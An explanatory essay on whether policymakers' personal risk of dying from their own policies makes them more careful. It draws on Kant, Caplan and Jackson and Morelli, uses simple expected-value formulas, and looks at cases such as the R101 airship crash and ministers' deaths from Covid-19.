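# Policymakers' personal risk of death from their own policies, and whether it changes their incentives

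## What does it mean for a policy to endanger its maker?

Policymakers, meaning people whose public office lets them make or vote on a policy, regularly make decisions that put lives at risk. They start and end wars, close or reopen schools during epidemics, and license technologies that can fail badly. Most of the people who die had no part in the decision, but occasionally a policy kills someone who made it. Philosophers, economists and political scientists have asked whether that possibility makes officials more careful. Much of their work concerns war.

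Self-preservation is about as strong a motive as people have, so a policy that could kill its makers ought to make them hesitate. Yet critics, including some who held high office themselves, have long accused rulers of sacrificing other people's lives. In *Freedom in America and the World*, a speech to the Republican convention, former US president Herbert Hoover (1944) said, "Older men declare war. But it is youth who must fight and die." In September 1970, the Senate was about to vote on Senator George McGovern's proposal to withdraw US forces from Vietnam by the end of 1971. Time reported that he told his colleagues every senator was partly responsible for sending 50,000 young Americans to an early grave. According to the reference publisher EBSCO, he also said of those who wanted to stay in the war that "it is not our blood that is being shed". The proposal lost 55 to 39.

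### Kant's argument

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued that a ruler who owns the state, and whose subjects have no say, goes to war lightly because he loses nothing by it. War takes away none of the pleasures of his table, his hunting, his country houses or his court, so he can decide on it "as on a pleasure party for the most trivial reasons" and leave his diplomats to find a justification. Where war needs the citizens' consent, Kant thought they would naturally be very cautious, because they would have to do the fighting, pay for it out of their own resources, repair the damage, and carry a national debt that they would never pay off. His explanation does not require kings to be crueller than their subjects.

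Death is only one of the burdens Kant lists, and most of the others are money and labour. His remedy gives a say to the people who already bear these burdens, so it leaves the ruler as safe as before. One could instead try to make the ruler bear them himself. Kant records in a footnote that a Greek emperor proposed to a Bulgarian prince that they settle their quarrel by a duel. The prince, likening his soldiers to a smith's tongs, replied that a smith who has tongs does not pick the glowing iron out of the fire with his bare hands.

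The argument's weak point is representation. Kant used "republic" to mean a state with representative government and an executive separate from the legislature; he thought direct democracy a kind of despotism. Citizens of a republic consent to war largely through delegates, and a delegate who votes for a war need not fight in it, which was McGovern's complaint. Kant offered no evidence beyond what seemed natural to him, but Jackson and Morelli later formalized the idea in *Political Bias and War*, and McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2017) tested it on conscription votes in the US Congress in *No Kin In The Game*.

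James Madison, in *Madison on Universal and Perpetual Peace*, had made a similar case in an American newspaper in 1792. He expected wars to continue as long as those who declared them spent public money that other people paid. Madison was more guarded than Kant in two ways. He saw that even a government under popular control could borrow to push the cost of a war onto later generations, and he wanted each generation to pay for its own wars. He also admitted that sometimes the society itself wants a war, in which case popular control of the government does not help to prevent it.

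### Personal stake, insulation and moral hazard

A policymaker's personal stake is the part of a decision's results, both good and bad, that falls on the policymaker or their family. Kant's king, for example, may gain territory and glory from a war while suffering little or none of its harm. This imbalance explains his conduct better than the size of his stake does.

In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) use "skin in the game" to mean sharing in the harm from one's own decisions. Their favourite example comes from the code of Hammurabi, about 3,800 years old, which required a builder to be put to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. The builder knows more about the house than the buyer or any inspector does, and he can save money on the foundations, where poor work is hard to detect. The threat of death gives him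 a reason not to use that advantage. Taleb and Sandis apply the same reasoning to war, and endorse the campaigner Ralph Nader's proposal that people who vote for a war should subject themselves or their relatives to the draft.

Taleb and Sandis also claim that exposure to harm removes people who unknowingly take bad risks, much as crashes eventually take bad drivers off the road. Economists tend to leave this effect out. A ruler who dies in his own failed war will not start another, whether or not he feared dying. Removing such people can improve the next government only if there is one, so it does not help against a disaster that kills nearly everybody. Taleb and Sandis argue from principle and historical examples, without data on officials. They think exposure is necessary to reduce risk but allow that it may not be sufficient.

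Insulation is whatever keeps a policy's harm from reaching its maker: protection, wealth, distance, exemption or delay. The prince's tongs and Madison's public debt are both examples. In *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (2003), the geographer Jared Diamond argued that elites are especially likely to profit at everyone else's expense when they can shut themselves off from the results, citing rich Americans who live in gated compounds and drink bottled water. He contrasted them with the Netherlands, where much of the land lies below sea level. Dutch colleagues told him that rich and poor alike live below the dikes, so everybody drowns if the dikes burst. After the flood of February 1953 killed nearly 2,000 people, the country spent billions on stronger barriers. The case illustrates the idea well, although the evidence that shared danger motivated the spending is what his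 hosts said on a drive through the countryside.

Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else bears the cost. Ethics Unwrapped's *Moral Hazard* gives the stock example of an owner who takes less care to prevent fires once he has insured the building. Political economists also use the term more loosely. McGuirk and colleagues note that it covers legislators who pursue private ends at the expense of voters who cannot observe their motives. In the narrower sense, moral hazard is a behavior, and insulation is a circumstance that may or may not lead to it. A president with a bunker is insulated, but if she would make the same decisions without it, there is no moral hazard, and removing the bunker would make her less safe without making anyone else safer.

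### Four routes from a decision to the decider's death

A decision can kill the person who made it in several quite different ways. The examples here are invented.

- Direct harm is injury or death that the policy's own physical effects cause to the person who made it. A health minister reopens the schools during an epidemic, her son brings the infection home, and she dies of it.
- Retaliation is violence against a policymaker by people or states opposed to the policy. An interior minister orders raids on a drug cartel, and the cartel's gunmen shoot him outside his house.
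- Punishment after office is exile, prison or death that others impose on a leader who has lost power. A president starts a border war and loses it, and the officers who overthrow him put him in front of a firing squad.
- A shared catastrophe is a disaster that would kill the decision-maker along with most or all other people. A prime minister believes a false radar warning and launches nuclear missiles, and she dies with most of humanity in the exchange and the famine that follows.

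A single figure for a policymaker's risk of death from a policy wouldn't be very useful, because it would combine probabilities that depend on different things. An official who lives like everyone else faces about the same risk of direct harm. If reopening the schools kills 5,000 people in a country of 50 million, the average citizen's risk of dying from it is 1 in 10,000. The minister's risk is similar, though somewhat higher if she is old and somewhat lower if she has a large house and good doctors.

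Retaliation, by contrast, depends on how angry the policy's opponents are and whether they can reach the minister, not on how many people the policy kills. Even a policy that saves thousands of lives can provoke it. Punishment after office depends on losing power, so a president who loses a small war is at greater risk of execution than one who wins a very bloody war. A disaster that kills most of humanity has no past frequency, so any estimate of its probability rests on argument. If it happens, though, the prime minister is about as likely to die as anyone else.

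Policymakers also differ in how much control they have over the risk. The health minister can do a lot to limit her own exposure. The interior minister's survival depends partly on the cartel, and the president's depends on his successors, who may have the most to gain from his death. A prime minister who acts with perfect restraint may still die in a nuclear war that another government starts.

For the public, the important thing is how officials make themselves safe. The health minister could protect other families as well as her own by keeping the schools closed, or protect only her own household by hiring a tutor for her son. The interior minister can surround himself with guards, which does nothing for anyone else, or call off the raids, which could leave the public worse off. The president could have kept himself safe at the start by staying out of the war. Once he is losing, peace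 may lead to his removal from office and then his death, so he may be better off fighting on while his soldiers keep dying.

Kant wanted states to forbid the use of assassins even against a wartime enemy, although the threat of assassination might seem to give his king the personal reason to avoid war that he lacked. Kant argued that without some trust in the enemy's character, nobody can conclude a peace, and the fighting turns into a war of extermination. He described the result as a "vast grave that swallows both the atrocities and their perpetrators", an early picture of a shared catastrophe. Such a catastrophe is the only case in which the prime minister cannot escape alone, unless she has a shelter that works. If she saves herself by preventing the war, she saves other people too.

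### Three questions that people run together

People sometimes dismiss a danger by saying that those in charge would never allow it, since they would die too. This argument depends on three claims, each of which can be false while the others are true: the risk to those in charge is real, they notice it, and noticing it leads them to choose what is good for the public.

Whether the risk is real depends on the hazard and how well the policymaker is insulated from it, not on anyone's state of mind. The senators McGovern addressed were in no danger of dying in Vietnam as conscripts, however seriously they took the war. The health minister is in danger from the epidemic even if she never thinks about it.

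Diamond sorts the failures of groups into four kinds: they fail to anticipate a problem, fail to perceive it once it has arrived, fail to try to solve it, or try and do not succeed. A personal stake matters most for the failure to try, and mainly when the people in charge profit from leaving the problem alone. It does much less for people who cannot see the problem. On Diamond's account, the Easter Islanders cut down every tree on their island, though they needed the trees for canoes and firewood, and they shared in their society's collapse. He also describes a Seattle timber company whose executives may not realise how bad the weeds have become on its land in Montana. His Dutch example supports the same point, since his hosts told him that rich and poor lived behind the same dikes, yet the heavy spending on barriers came after the sea had broken in.

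A person can also know that a risk exists but misjudge its size. Taleb and Sandis concede in a footnote that overconfident chief executives who invest heavily in their own companies end up taking more risk, with their own money as well as other people's. Madison seems to have been concerned about inattention when he asked that war taxes include some that people would feel directly, to "keep the people awake". People can overestimate a risk too. A minister who has just received a death threat may think about it far more than about an infection that is more likely to kill him.

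An official who clearly sees a real risk to himself will act on it, but his response may not suit everyone else. The interior minister who calls off the raids, for example, has understood his position correctly. Jackson and Morelli point out that a democratic leader who expects to lose office after a defeat may give the costs of war too much weight compared with what the country stands to gain, so a personal stake can make a leader more timid than the public would want. Kant assumed that caution about war is good for the citizens. He was surely right about wars that a king starts for amusement, but caution is less clearly good for a country under attack, where a ruler who expected to die in any war might surrender to an invader whom the citizens would rather fight.

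## How large must the risk be to outweigh other motives?

An official who correctly sees that a policy might kill her may still support it because it could win her votes, please her donors or raise her standing in her party. Fear of death will change her decision only if the risk is large compared with these gains, a comparison that a short formula can express.

### A selfish senator

Suppose a senator who cares only about herself has to vote on licensing a dangerous technology. A yes vote brings her a private gain worth B in money. If the Senate grants the licence, her chance of death rises by Δp. She values her life at V. Her pivotality, π, is the probability that her vote decides the outcome.

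Pivotality matters because the senator bears most of the risk however she votes. Say that the licence has a 60% chance of passing if she votes no and a 61% chance if she votes yes. Her vote then adds one percentage point, so π is 1/100, and a yes vote costs her only a hundredth of what the licence itself would cost her. She votes yes when

B > π × Δp × V

There is no π on the left because voters and donors mostly reward the position she takes. A senator who backs a popular war gets the credit even if the measure passes by forty votes, but her vote adds to the danger only if it is decisive. Some gains do depend on the result. If the licence would bring a factory to her state, she can count only π times the factory's value to her. As π approaches zero, the factory and the danger both stop affecting her calculation, and only the reward for taking the position still counts.

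With V at $10 million, the figures are as follows.

| Chance that her vote decides (π) | Cost to her of a 1% risk of death | Cost to her if the policy would certainly kill her |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (she decides alone) | $100,000 | $10 million |
| 1/100 | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| 1/1,000 | $100 | $10,000 |

Now suppose that a yes vote secures her re-election, which is worth $500,000 to her. If she decides alone, she votes yes whenever her risk of death is below 5%. If π is 1/100, she votes yes at any risk, because voting for a policy certain to kill her has an expected cost of only $100,000. But a single policy vote rarely decides an election. If it raises her chance of re-election by ten percentage points, B is $50,000, and the break-even risk is 0.5% if she decides alone and 50% if π is 1/100.

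The same 1% risk to all 335 million Americans would mean 3.35 million expected deaths. At $10 million each, that is about $33.5 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. The senator's own share is $100,000, even if she decides alone.

A member's pivotality, π, depends on how close the vote is, so it isn't simply 1/100 in a chamber of 100 members. When McGovern's proposal lost by 16 votes, no single senator could have changed the result by switching sides. π is much higher in a close vote, and higher for a party leader who can bring others along. Even a president who decides alone may have less influence over the danger than she seems to, because another country might build the technology anyway. The formula predicts that most legislators, on most votes, will be nearly indifferent to small personal risks, although the conscription votes that McGuirk and colleagues studied contradict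 this prediction.

### Putting a price on one's own life

The $10 million figure is a value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their own risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This does not mean that any of them would accept certain death for $10 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, since updated) gives a figure of $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Using $14.2 million would raise the sole decider's stake from $100,000 to $142,000, which would not change the conclusions here.

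*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this rate to the possibility that advanced AI kills everyone. Jones, a Stanford economist, starts from a 1% chance of extinction. At $10 million a life, avoiding that risk is worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person (about $85,000). For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He calls the calculation selfish because it gives no weight to future generations. In his central case, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years on reducing the danger.

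That last number looks too high on his own assumptions. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that. Each person would therefore give up about $85,000 to cut their risk of death by a quarter of a percentage point, a reduction worth $25,000 at his value of life. The model seems to compare one year's spending with ten years' benefit. His large estimate of what people would pay to eliminate the whole risk does not depend on this.

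Jones estimates what selfish people would want if they could decide together, which may be far from what any of them would do separately. His estimate therefore does not establish that self-interest is enough to make a country deal with AI risk. He models a single representative person whose choice is everybody's choice, which amounts to setting π at 1. On the same assumptions, each dollar that one American spent alone would buy her about a billionth of a dollar's worth of safety. Jones recognises this problem for companies, citing "huge externalities to the actions taken by the A.I. labs", meaning harms that fall on outsiders.

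V is also a poor guide to what some officials would do, because it is a rate for small risks and becomes inaccurate when scaled up to large ones. One round of Russian roulette carries a one in six chance of death, which the formula prices at about $1.7 million, yet most people would refuse to play for that sum because they could not spend it if they died. The formula therefore understates how strongly a large risk should deter a sole decider. It is more accurate for a legislator whose π is 1/1,000, since even if a policy were certain to kill her, her own vote would add only a 0.1% risk of death.

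Great wealth raises V, because each dollar matters less to someone who has many. Jones values the remaining life of an average American at about 180 times a year's consumption, and consumption per person was around $56,000 in 2023. If the same multiple held for someone who spends $5.6 million a year, V would be about $1 billion, and a 1% risk of death would be as bad for them as losing $10 million. Rich leaders are not necessarily more cautious, though, because a leader who wants power or a place in history would also give up more dollars for it than a poorer person would, so B rises along with V.

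Old age, by contrast, makes the risk matter less. Jones values the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years to live at $10 million, and cuts this to $7.5 million for the same person ten years later. By that rule, someone with ten years left has a V of $2.5 million, so a 1% risk of death is equivalent to losing $25,000, unless he hopes that the dangerous technology will lengthen his life. Regulators have been wary of adjusting for age. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission decided in 2024 to value minors' lives at twice the adult rate, and withdrew the policy in February 2026. Regulators may have good reasons to treat all lives alike, but an official doesn't have to do so when weighing a risk to her own life.

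V can also fall because the world has become more dangerous. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out that a purely selfish person has no reason to distinguish her own death from human extinction, because either one ends her life. The risk of either makes her future less certain, which gives her a reason to enjoy things now. A constant 2.5% yearly chance of death gives a person about 40 more years on average, and an extra 1% yearly chance of extinction cuts this to about 29. Because she then has less future to protect, Growiec and Prettner conclude that acknowledging the danger weakens the incentive to prevent it. This is persuasive for slow projects, and for precautions against one danger while others remain. It is less persuasive for a measure that would remove the extinction risk altogether, because such a measure adds more years to her life when the risk is higher.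 It would add about 11 years in this example, and about 18 if the yearly extinction risk were 2%.

### When a false belief costs nothing

So far the senator has known the size of the risk, but she may prefer not to know it. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that people enjoy some beliefs more than others, and indulge the enjoyable ones when being wrong does them little harm. He calls this "rational irrationality". The older idea of rational ignorance is that voters stop looking for the truth because the search is tiring, but Caplan goes further and thinks they avoid the truth.

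He describes two kinds of policy error. In the first, a case of insulation, a mad scientist too vain to imagine failure releases a virus that kills millions, but he is immune, so his vanity does him no harm. In the second, a hiring committee chooses between two candidates, and every member will suffer if it picks the worse one. But each member has only a slight influence on the decision, so most of the harm from any member's carelessness falls on the others. A cabinet discussing a war that could kill all its members is in much the same position as the committee.

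Caplan's calculation for voters has the same form as the senator's. If policy A is worth D dollars more to a voter than policy B, wrongly voting for B costs him, in expectation, D times the chance that his vote decides the election. In a national election, that chance is practically zero. For the senator, D is Δp × V. If π, the chance that her vote decides, is 1/1,000 and she persuades herself that a 1% danger is imaginary, her mistake costs her $100 in expectation. That is a small loss if admitting the danger would mean quarrelling with her party or regretting her past votes.

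The theory doesn't require anyone to make this calculation. Caplan suggests that people believe what feels best by default but watch for situations in which an error would hurt them. His students got angry when he taught that pushing up wages increases unemployment, yet they did not ask for a million dollars a year when they applied for jobs. He also cites the Italian political theorist Gaetano Mosca on Muslim soldiers who believed that death in a holy war led to paradise, most of whom ran away when they were losing. If Caplan's interpretation is right, the prospect of death can change what people believe as well as what they do.

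His best example of a policymaker is Joseph Stalin. Marxist philosophers objected to genetics and modern physics. Stalin adopted the doctrines of Trofim Lysenko, a quack who rejected genetics, as official biology. The state dismissed thousands of geneticists and plant biologists but spared physicists. Lavrenty Beria, the political head of the Soviet atomic project, asked its chief scientist, Igor Kurchatov, whether relativity and quantum mechanics contradicted materialism. Kurchatov answered that if the Soviet Union rejected them, it would have to reject the bomb too. The authorities then abruptly cancelled a conference meant to start a purge of physicists.

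Stalin had the power to decide policy on both farming and nuclear weapons, so pivotality cannot explain the difference. On Caplan's account, Stalin had learned from decades of hunger that famine posed little threat to the Soviet state, but he badly wanted nuclear weapons. A policymaker can have complete control over a decision and still think carelessly about it if the harm falls on other people. Alternatively, Stalin may simply have cared more about weapons than about farming and never deceived himself about either. Caplan says that a series of examples cannot prove him right.

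The same reasoning gives different answers for different people involved with AI. An ordinary voter has almost no influence over whether AI kills everyone, so he can believe whatever is comforting or sounds clever to his friends. A laboratory worker is in roughly the position of a backbench legislator, with more influence than a voter but still very little. If her work raised the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, the added risk to her own life would be valued at $100, which is trivial compared with her salary, while the cost to all Americans would be $33.5 billion.

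Heads of government and company leaders are in a different position. Suppose that a company leader has an even chance of determining whether anyone builds a system with a 10% chance of killing everybody. Going ahead adds 5 percentage points to his own risk of death, which is equivalent to a loss of $500,000 under the formula. The true deterrent is probably greater because V understates the value of avoiding large risks. He therefore has a strong selfish reason to find out whether the danger is real, but he might proceed even if it is, if he expected to become one of the most powerful people in the world.

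Elections may also weaken the pressure on a head of government to get the facts right. In a 2006 essay with the same title as his book, Caplan suggested that leaders may have risen to the top because they sincerely share popular prejudices. Voters who face no personal consequences for a false belief can elect a president who shares it, even if acting on it in office could kill her.

### Why the ratio can matter more than the size of the stake

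A bigger personal stake does not always make for better decisions, as Jackson and Morelli show with a model of a leader who decides alone whether her country attacks another. She controls some share of her country's wealth, which war puts at risk, and would receive some share of the spoils. Her political bias is the second share divided by the first, so a leader with 2% of the spoils and 1% of the wealth has a bias of 2. More generally, political bias is the gap between a leader's ratio of benefit to cost from a policy and the country's ratio.

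War destroys a fraction C of each country's wealth, and the winner takes a fraction G of the loser's. If q is the chance of winning, the leader attacks when

bias × q × G × (the enemy's wealth) > [C + (1 − q) × G] × (her own country's wealth)

In one of their examples, both countries have wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning. War costs each country 10% of its wealth (C = 0.1), and the winner takes 40% of the loser's (G = 0.4). The attacking country can expect to gain 20 and lose 30, so it should stay at peace. A leader with 1% of the wealth and 1% of the spoils expects to gain 0.2 and lose 0.3, and one with half of each expects to gain 10 and lose 15, so both stay at peace. But a leader with 1% of the wealth and 2% of the spoils expects to gain 0.4 and lose 0.3, so she attacks. Any leader whose share of the spoils is more than 1.5 times her share of the wealth (a bias above 1.5) would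 also attack.

A selfish leader who bears costs and benefits, including risks to life, in the same ratio as the country therefore chooses as the country would, however small her shares are. For example, suppose a technology would give every American $50,000 and a 1% chance of death. At V = $10 million, the risk is equivalent to losing $100,000, so the technology is bad for the public and equally bad for a president who gets what everybody else gets. If her donors would give her another $60,000 for adopting it, she would benefit overall. Doubling all her gains and all her risks would not change her decision.

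This seems to conflict with the senator's case, in which a small stake was easily outweighed. The cases differ because Jackson and Morelli's leader gains from a war only if it happens, while the senator receives B for her position whatever the outcome. If the leader were one of many people voting on the war, π would multiply both sides of the comparison and cancel out. For the senator, π doesn't multiply B, so the size of the rest of her stake matters a great deal, since it must outweigh B even after being multiplied by π. Legislators are often in the senator's position, and autocrats less often.

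Jackson and Morelli also find that two unbiased leaders can always avoid war if each can pay the other off and trust the agreement. War destroys wealth, so some payment always leaves both countries better off than fighting would. They use this to explain why democracies rarely fight each other, assuming that democratic leaders are less biased. The explanation fits the pattern, but the model includes no data on how much actual leaders stood to gain or lose.

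Citizens may even prefer a biased leader. In the same example, a leader with a bias of 3 who faces an unbiased one can extract a payment of 10 without fighting, because her threat to attack is believable. Her citizens benefit from her recklessness unless the other leader also has a bias of 3, which makes war unavoidable. Citizens who profit from such threats have little reason to make their leader bear a greater share of the risks.

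### Officials who care about other people

An obvious objection to all this is that officials are not purely selfish. If the senator values the lives of her husband and two children as highly as her own, a 1% risk to the whole household costs her $400,000 as a sole decider. She probably also cares a little about strangers. Let N be the number of other people at risk, and α the weight she gives to each of their lives compared with her own. Leaving her family aside, she now votes yes when

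B > π × Δp × V × (1 + αN)

Even a tiny α makes a large difference when N is 335 million. If a policymaker values a stranger's life at one millionth of her own, αN is 335. When π is 1/1,000, her own 1% risk counts for $100 and the risk to everyone else counts for $33,500. Her own death matters more to her than everybody else's combined only if α is below about one in 335 million. She should also add what other people would gain from the policy, weighted by α, or she would reject every useful technology that carried some danger. As αN grows, her career and her own survival matter less by comparison, and she chooses whatever she thinks is best for the public.

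Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan used this idea in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007) to explain why people vote at all. In *Voting is Rational After All* (Naked Capitalism, 2008), Gelman explains that the chance of casting the decisive vote is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the electorate, while the total benefit to the country grows with its population, so the product of the two stays about constant. Suppose that one of 335 million voters has a one in 335 million chance of casting the vote that averts a 1% risk to everyone. Voting would be worth three hundredths of a cent to him for his own safety. If he valued each stranger at a thousandth of himself, the benefit to others would add about $100, which may well be enough to make him vote.

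This is a difficulty for Caplan's argument, because he agrees that voters are mostly unselfish. If a voter cares about the whole country, a mistaken vote matters to him even when his own interests are safe, so he has a reason to get the facts right. Caplan could reply that people can enjoy feeling public-spirited without checking whether the policy works. The Naked Capitalism piece allows for this, since people can vote for the social benefit even if they are wrong about what it is. An official who cares deeply about the public may then support a dangerous policy because she believes it is safe.

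Concern for others does not necessarily grow with their number, though the formula assumes it does. A policymaker may feel much the same about three million deaths as about three thousand. In that case α is far smaller for the larger disaster and αN hardly rises, while the deaths of her husband and children would still count in full.

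## How often do officials die from the effects of their own policies?

The selfish senator example used a 1% risk of death to keep the arithmetic easy. A realistic figure would require counting the officials who died of direct harm from their own policies. The large studies of politicians' mortality do not include such a count, because they record when each politician died and, at most, whether the death was natural. Better evidence exists on a few famous accidents, ministers who died of Covid-19, and parliaments' losses in wartime. This evidence suggests that the risk is far below 1% in an ordinary year, though it can come close to 1% in a world war.

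### Ministers killed by new machines

William Huskisson, the MP for Liverpool and a former cabinet minister, helped bring about the Liverpool and Manchester Railway. At its opening on 15 September 1830, he climbed down from his train to talk to the prime minister, the Duke of Wellington, and a locomotive on the other track fatally injured him. In February 1844, the US navy took a party of dignitaries down the Potomac on its new warship, USS Princeton. One of the guns exploded and killed six people, including the Secretary of State, Abel Upshur, and the Secretary of the Navy, Thomas Gilmer. Upshur had run the navy when it began building the ship, but Gilmer had held his post for less than two weeks.

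Both outings were celebrations, and the victims had little reason to think they were in danger, so their deaths don't show how officials respond to a danger they have noticed. Lord Thomson and Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, however, had both heard warnings before they died, Thomson in the airship R101 in 1930 and Nedelin beside a Soviet missile in 1960.

In 1924 Thomson, Britain's air minister, launched the government programme that built R101, a 777-foot hydrogen airship meant to shorten the journey to India. The programme was late and over budget when he returned to office in 1929. R101 left for Karachi on the evening of 4 October 1930 and crashed in northern France just after two the next morning. The crash and the fire that followed killed 48 of the 54 people on board, including Thomson. *The R.101 story* (Davison 2015) reconstructs the events from official files, diaries and letters.

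Thomson publicly promised in October 1929 that nobody would press the technical staff to attempt a long flight before everything was ready, and in June 1930 he assured the House of Lords that nobody would rush the project while he was in charge. Six weeks later he wrote to the senior official responsible that he "must insist" on keeping to the programme for the Indian flight, "as I have made my plans accordingly". He wanted to show the self-governing countries of the empire, whose representatives were meeting in London that autumn, that airships could reach India as well as Canada. According to Davison, he also expected to become Viceroy of India. Several officials, including Sir Sefton Brancker, the Director of Civil Aviation, and Reginald Colmore, the Director of Airship Development, asked him to wait, but he refused.

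The timetable left almost no time for testing. Engineers had just lengthened R101 to give it more lift and fitted two new reversible engines. The ship made only one trial flight after these changes, on 1 October. The crew had planned to stay up for 24 hours but came down after 16, and a faulty oil cooler kept them from running all the engines at full speed. According to a technical report written after the crash, the trial proved nothing about how the ship would behave on a long flight at speed in rough weather. Three days after the trial, R101 set off into worsening weather.

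People disagreed at the time about how much Thomson's impatience mattered. Air Marshal Sir John Higgins, who had received the minute, had to tell the public inquiry whether it had influenced events, and the headline of the Press Association's *Loss of the R101* reports a "denial of undue haste". One of Colmore's colleagues testified that Colmore had said he would not take risks even under pressure from Thomson. But John Moore-Brabazon, one of two experts who assisted the inquiry, put political pressure first in his notes on what was to blame. Davison also thinks Thomson's pressure clearly hastened the departure, and the sequence of events supports this view.

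R101 had trouble lifting its load, and Davison surmises that Thomson never grasped how serious this was, since he brought champagne and a carpet weighing 149 pounds. Colmore decided how much bad news to pass up to the minister, and nobody in the ministry had enough experience with airships to check what he said. Yet Thomson knew that the ship was experimental. That July he had turned away would-be passengers because, he said, only experts should travel in the airships, "with the possible exception of myself". Caplan would expect a man to give up a comfortable belief once it put his life at risk, but Thomson does not seem to have realised that his confidence in R101 could kill him.

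Men who knew more than Thomson also went, so ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. Brancker had advised against the flight without further testing, and then, as a former ministry official recalled, lobbied hard for a seat. The captain, Carmichael Irwin, and the engineer Michael Rope both knew that the lengthened ship needed much more test flying. All three died, though unlike the senator, each could have avoided the risk entirely by staying at home. They probably thought the ship would complete the flight, and after years of work on airships they may have found it harder to stay behind than to go.

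Thomson's presence may have made the flight more dangerous. Thomas Cave-Browne-Cave, who was in charge of the engines, later thought the fatal mistake was insisting on taking the minister to India in style and getting him home in time for the conference. He believed R101 could almost certainly have reached India if it had not carried Thomson, the other passengers and their extra weight, and if Colmore had been free to choose the date. Cave-Browne-Cave had an interest in defending his own work, but the deadline existed largely because the minister was going.

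The crash also gives little support to Taleb and Sandis's idea that exposure to harm removes people who take bad risks. It killed the minister who had set the timetable, but also nearly everyone in England who understood airships, as a US congressional inquiry later heard. On 16 October, eleven days after the crash, the Chief of the Air Staff asked for R101's sister ship, R100, to fly to India instead. Hugh Dowding, the officer now responsible for airships, replied within a day that R100 was unfit to fly and had no crew for the journey. Britain abandoned the airship programme in 1931.

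Nedelin is harder to excuse as a layman, because he was an artillery officer who commanded the Soviet Union's missile forces. He was also a deputy minister of defence. In October 1960 he was supervising the first launch of the R-16, an intercontinental missile that the leadership wanted launched before the anniversary of the revolution on 7 November. When faults appeared in the fuelled missile, the safe course was to drain it before making repairs, but that would have meant missing the date, so technicians worked on it with the fuel inside. Survivors recalled that Nedelin sat on a chair a short distance from the missile and dismissed suggestions that he move. On 24 October the second-stage engine ignited on the pad, and he was among those killed. In 1994 a state commission put the death toll at 78.

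Nedelin stayed there even though he could see the danger. He was under pressure from his superiors, and he had spent his life in an army that expected officers to stay calm under fire. Moving back would have meant admitting that the men working on the missile were in danger too. Sitting there probably also made it harder for his subordinates to leave. A leader who shares a risk to reassure others has a reason to play it down, and this may cancel much of the caution that the risk would otherwise produce.

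### Covid-19

An epidemic is a better test than a launch because officials cannot avoid it just by staying away from a machine. Falisse, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *Why have so many African leaders died of COVID-19?*, searched news reports for ministers and heads of state who had died of the disease. They found 24 deaths worldwide in the year to 6 February 2021, or 0.60% of all such officials. Their highest estimate for men of about the same age in the general population was 0.17%. They describe the difference as significant, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. If ministers had been at no greater risk than other people, chance alone would have produced a gap this large about 9% of the time.

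Seventeen of the 24 deaths were in Africa, where 1.33% of ministers died. The published percentages imply that about 0.26% of ministers died in the rest of the world, only slightly above the rate for other men of their age. Falisse and colleagues think that politicians everywhere were more exposed because they travel, hold meetings and attend rallies. More than 40% of the African countries that held an election that year had at least one minister die, compared with 10% of those that did not. Falisse and colleagues also suggest that African ministers may have been at greater risk because hospitals at home were weak and travel restrictions kept them from the foreign clinics they normally used. Death rates for ordinary people in Africa are also uncertain, because the comparison covers only nine countries.

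Not all of these deaths are direct harm as defined here. A minister who supported strict controls could still catch the virus in a cabinet meeting. Zimbabwe lost four ministers, more than any other country in the count, although Falisse and colleagues list it among the countries that already had a strong response. Ambrose Dlamini, the prime minister of eSwatini, died after becoming ill with Covid-19, but he had diabetes, which would have raised his risk under any policy.

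The two best examples of leaders dying from their own policies are only suspected cases, both from the Covid-19 pandemic. Burundi's president, Pierre Nkurunziza, died in June 2020, officially of cardiac arrest, after his government had played down the epidemic and expelled the World Health Organization's representative. Tanzania's president, John Magufuli, recommended prayer and untested herbal medicine, and his government stopped reporting cases. He died in March 2021, officially of heart complications, after several weeks out of public view. Many people believed that both men had Covid-19, but neither government confirmed it.

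Some governments changed policy around the time of these deaths. Within three weeks of Nkurunziza's death, his successor had called the virus Burundi's greatest enemy. On 22 February 2021, Magufuli told Tanzanians to wear masks, three days after the death of his chief secretary, which much of the media also attributed to Covid-19. In Malawi, where a minister was confirmed to have died of Covid-19, the president cited the death when arguing for new restrictions. Countries that already had strong measures did not change course. The deaths may have frightened leaders who had been denying the danger, but deaths among ministers also tend to occur when an epidemic is getting worse, which is itself a reason to tighten policy. In Burundi a new president made the change, so it is weak evidence of how fear of death would have affected Nkurunziza.

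Leaders who fell ill and recovered are a more direct test, and they did not respond as a simple model of self-interest predicts. In early March 2020 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, boasted of shaking hands with everybody at a hospital. He announced a lockdown before he tested positive for Covid later that month, so his illness cannot explain that decision. He spent three nights in intensive care in April, and afterwards started a campaign against obesity because he thought his weight had made his illness worse. But when his scientific advisers recommended a short lockdown in September, he resisted until the end of October. His illness seems to have influenced his obesity policy more than his Covid policy.

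Donald Trump received experimental treatment for Covid-19 in October 2020, left hospital after three nights, and told Americans not to be afraid of the virus. Brazil's president, Jair Bolsonaro, caught it in July 2020 and kept playing it down. According to *Investigating the ‘Bolsonaro effect’ on the spread of the Covid-19 pandemic*, he had called the disease a "little flu" and discouraged social distancing, and official sources reported almost 700,000 deaths in Brazil by the end of 2022. A mild case, or a severe one followed by excellent care, may persuade a leader that he was right. These cases are too few to establish a pattern, and nobody knows what the leaders would have done if they had stayed well.

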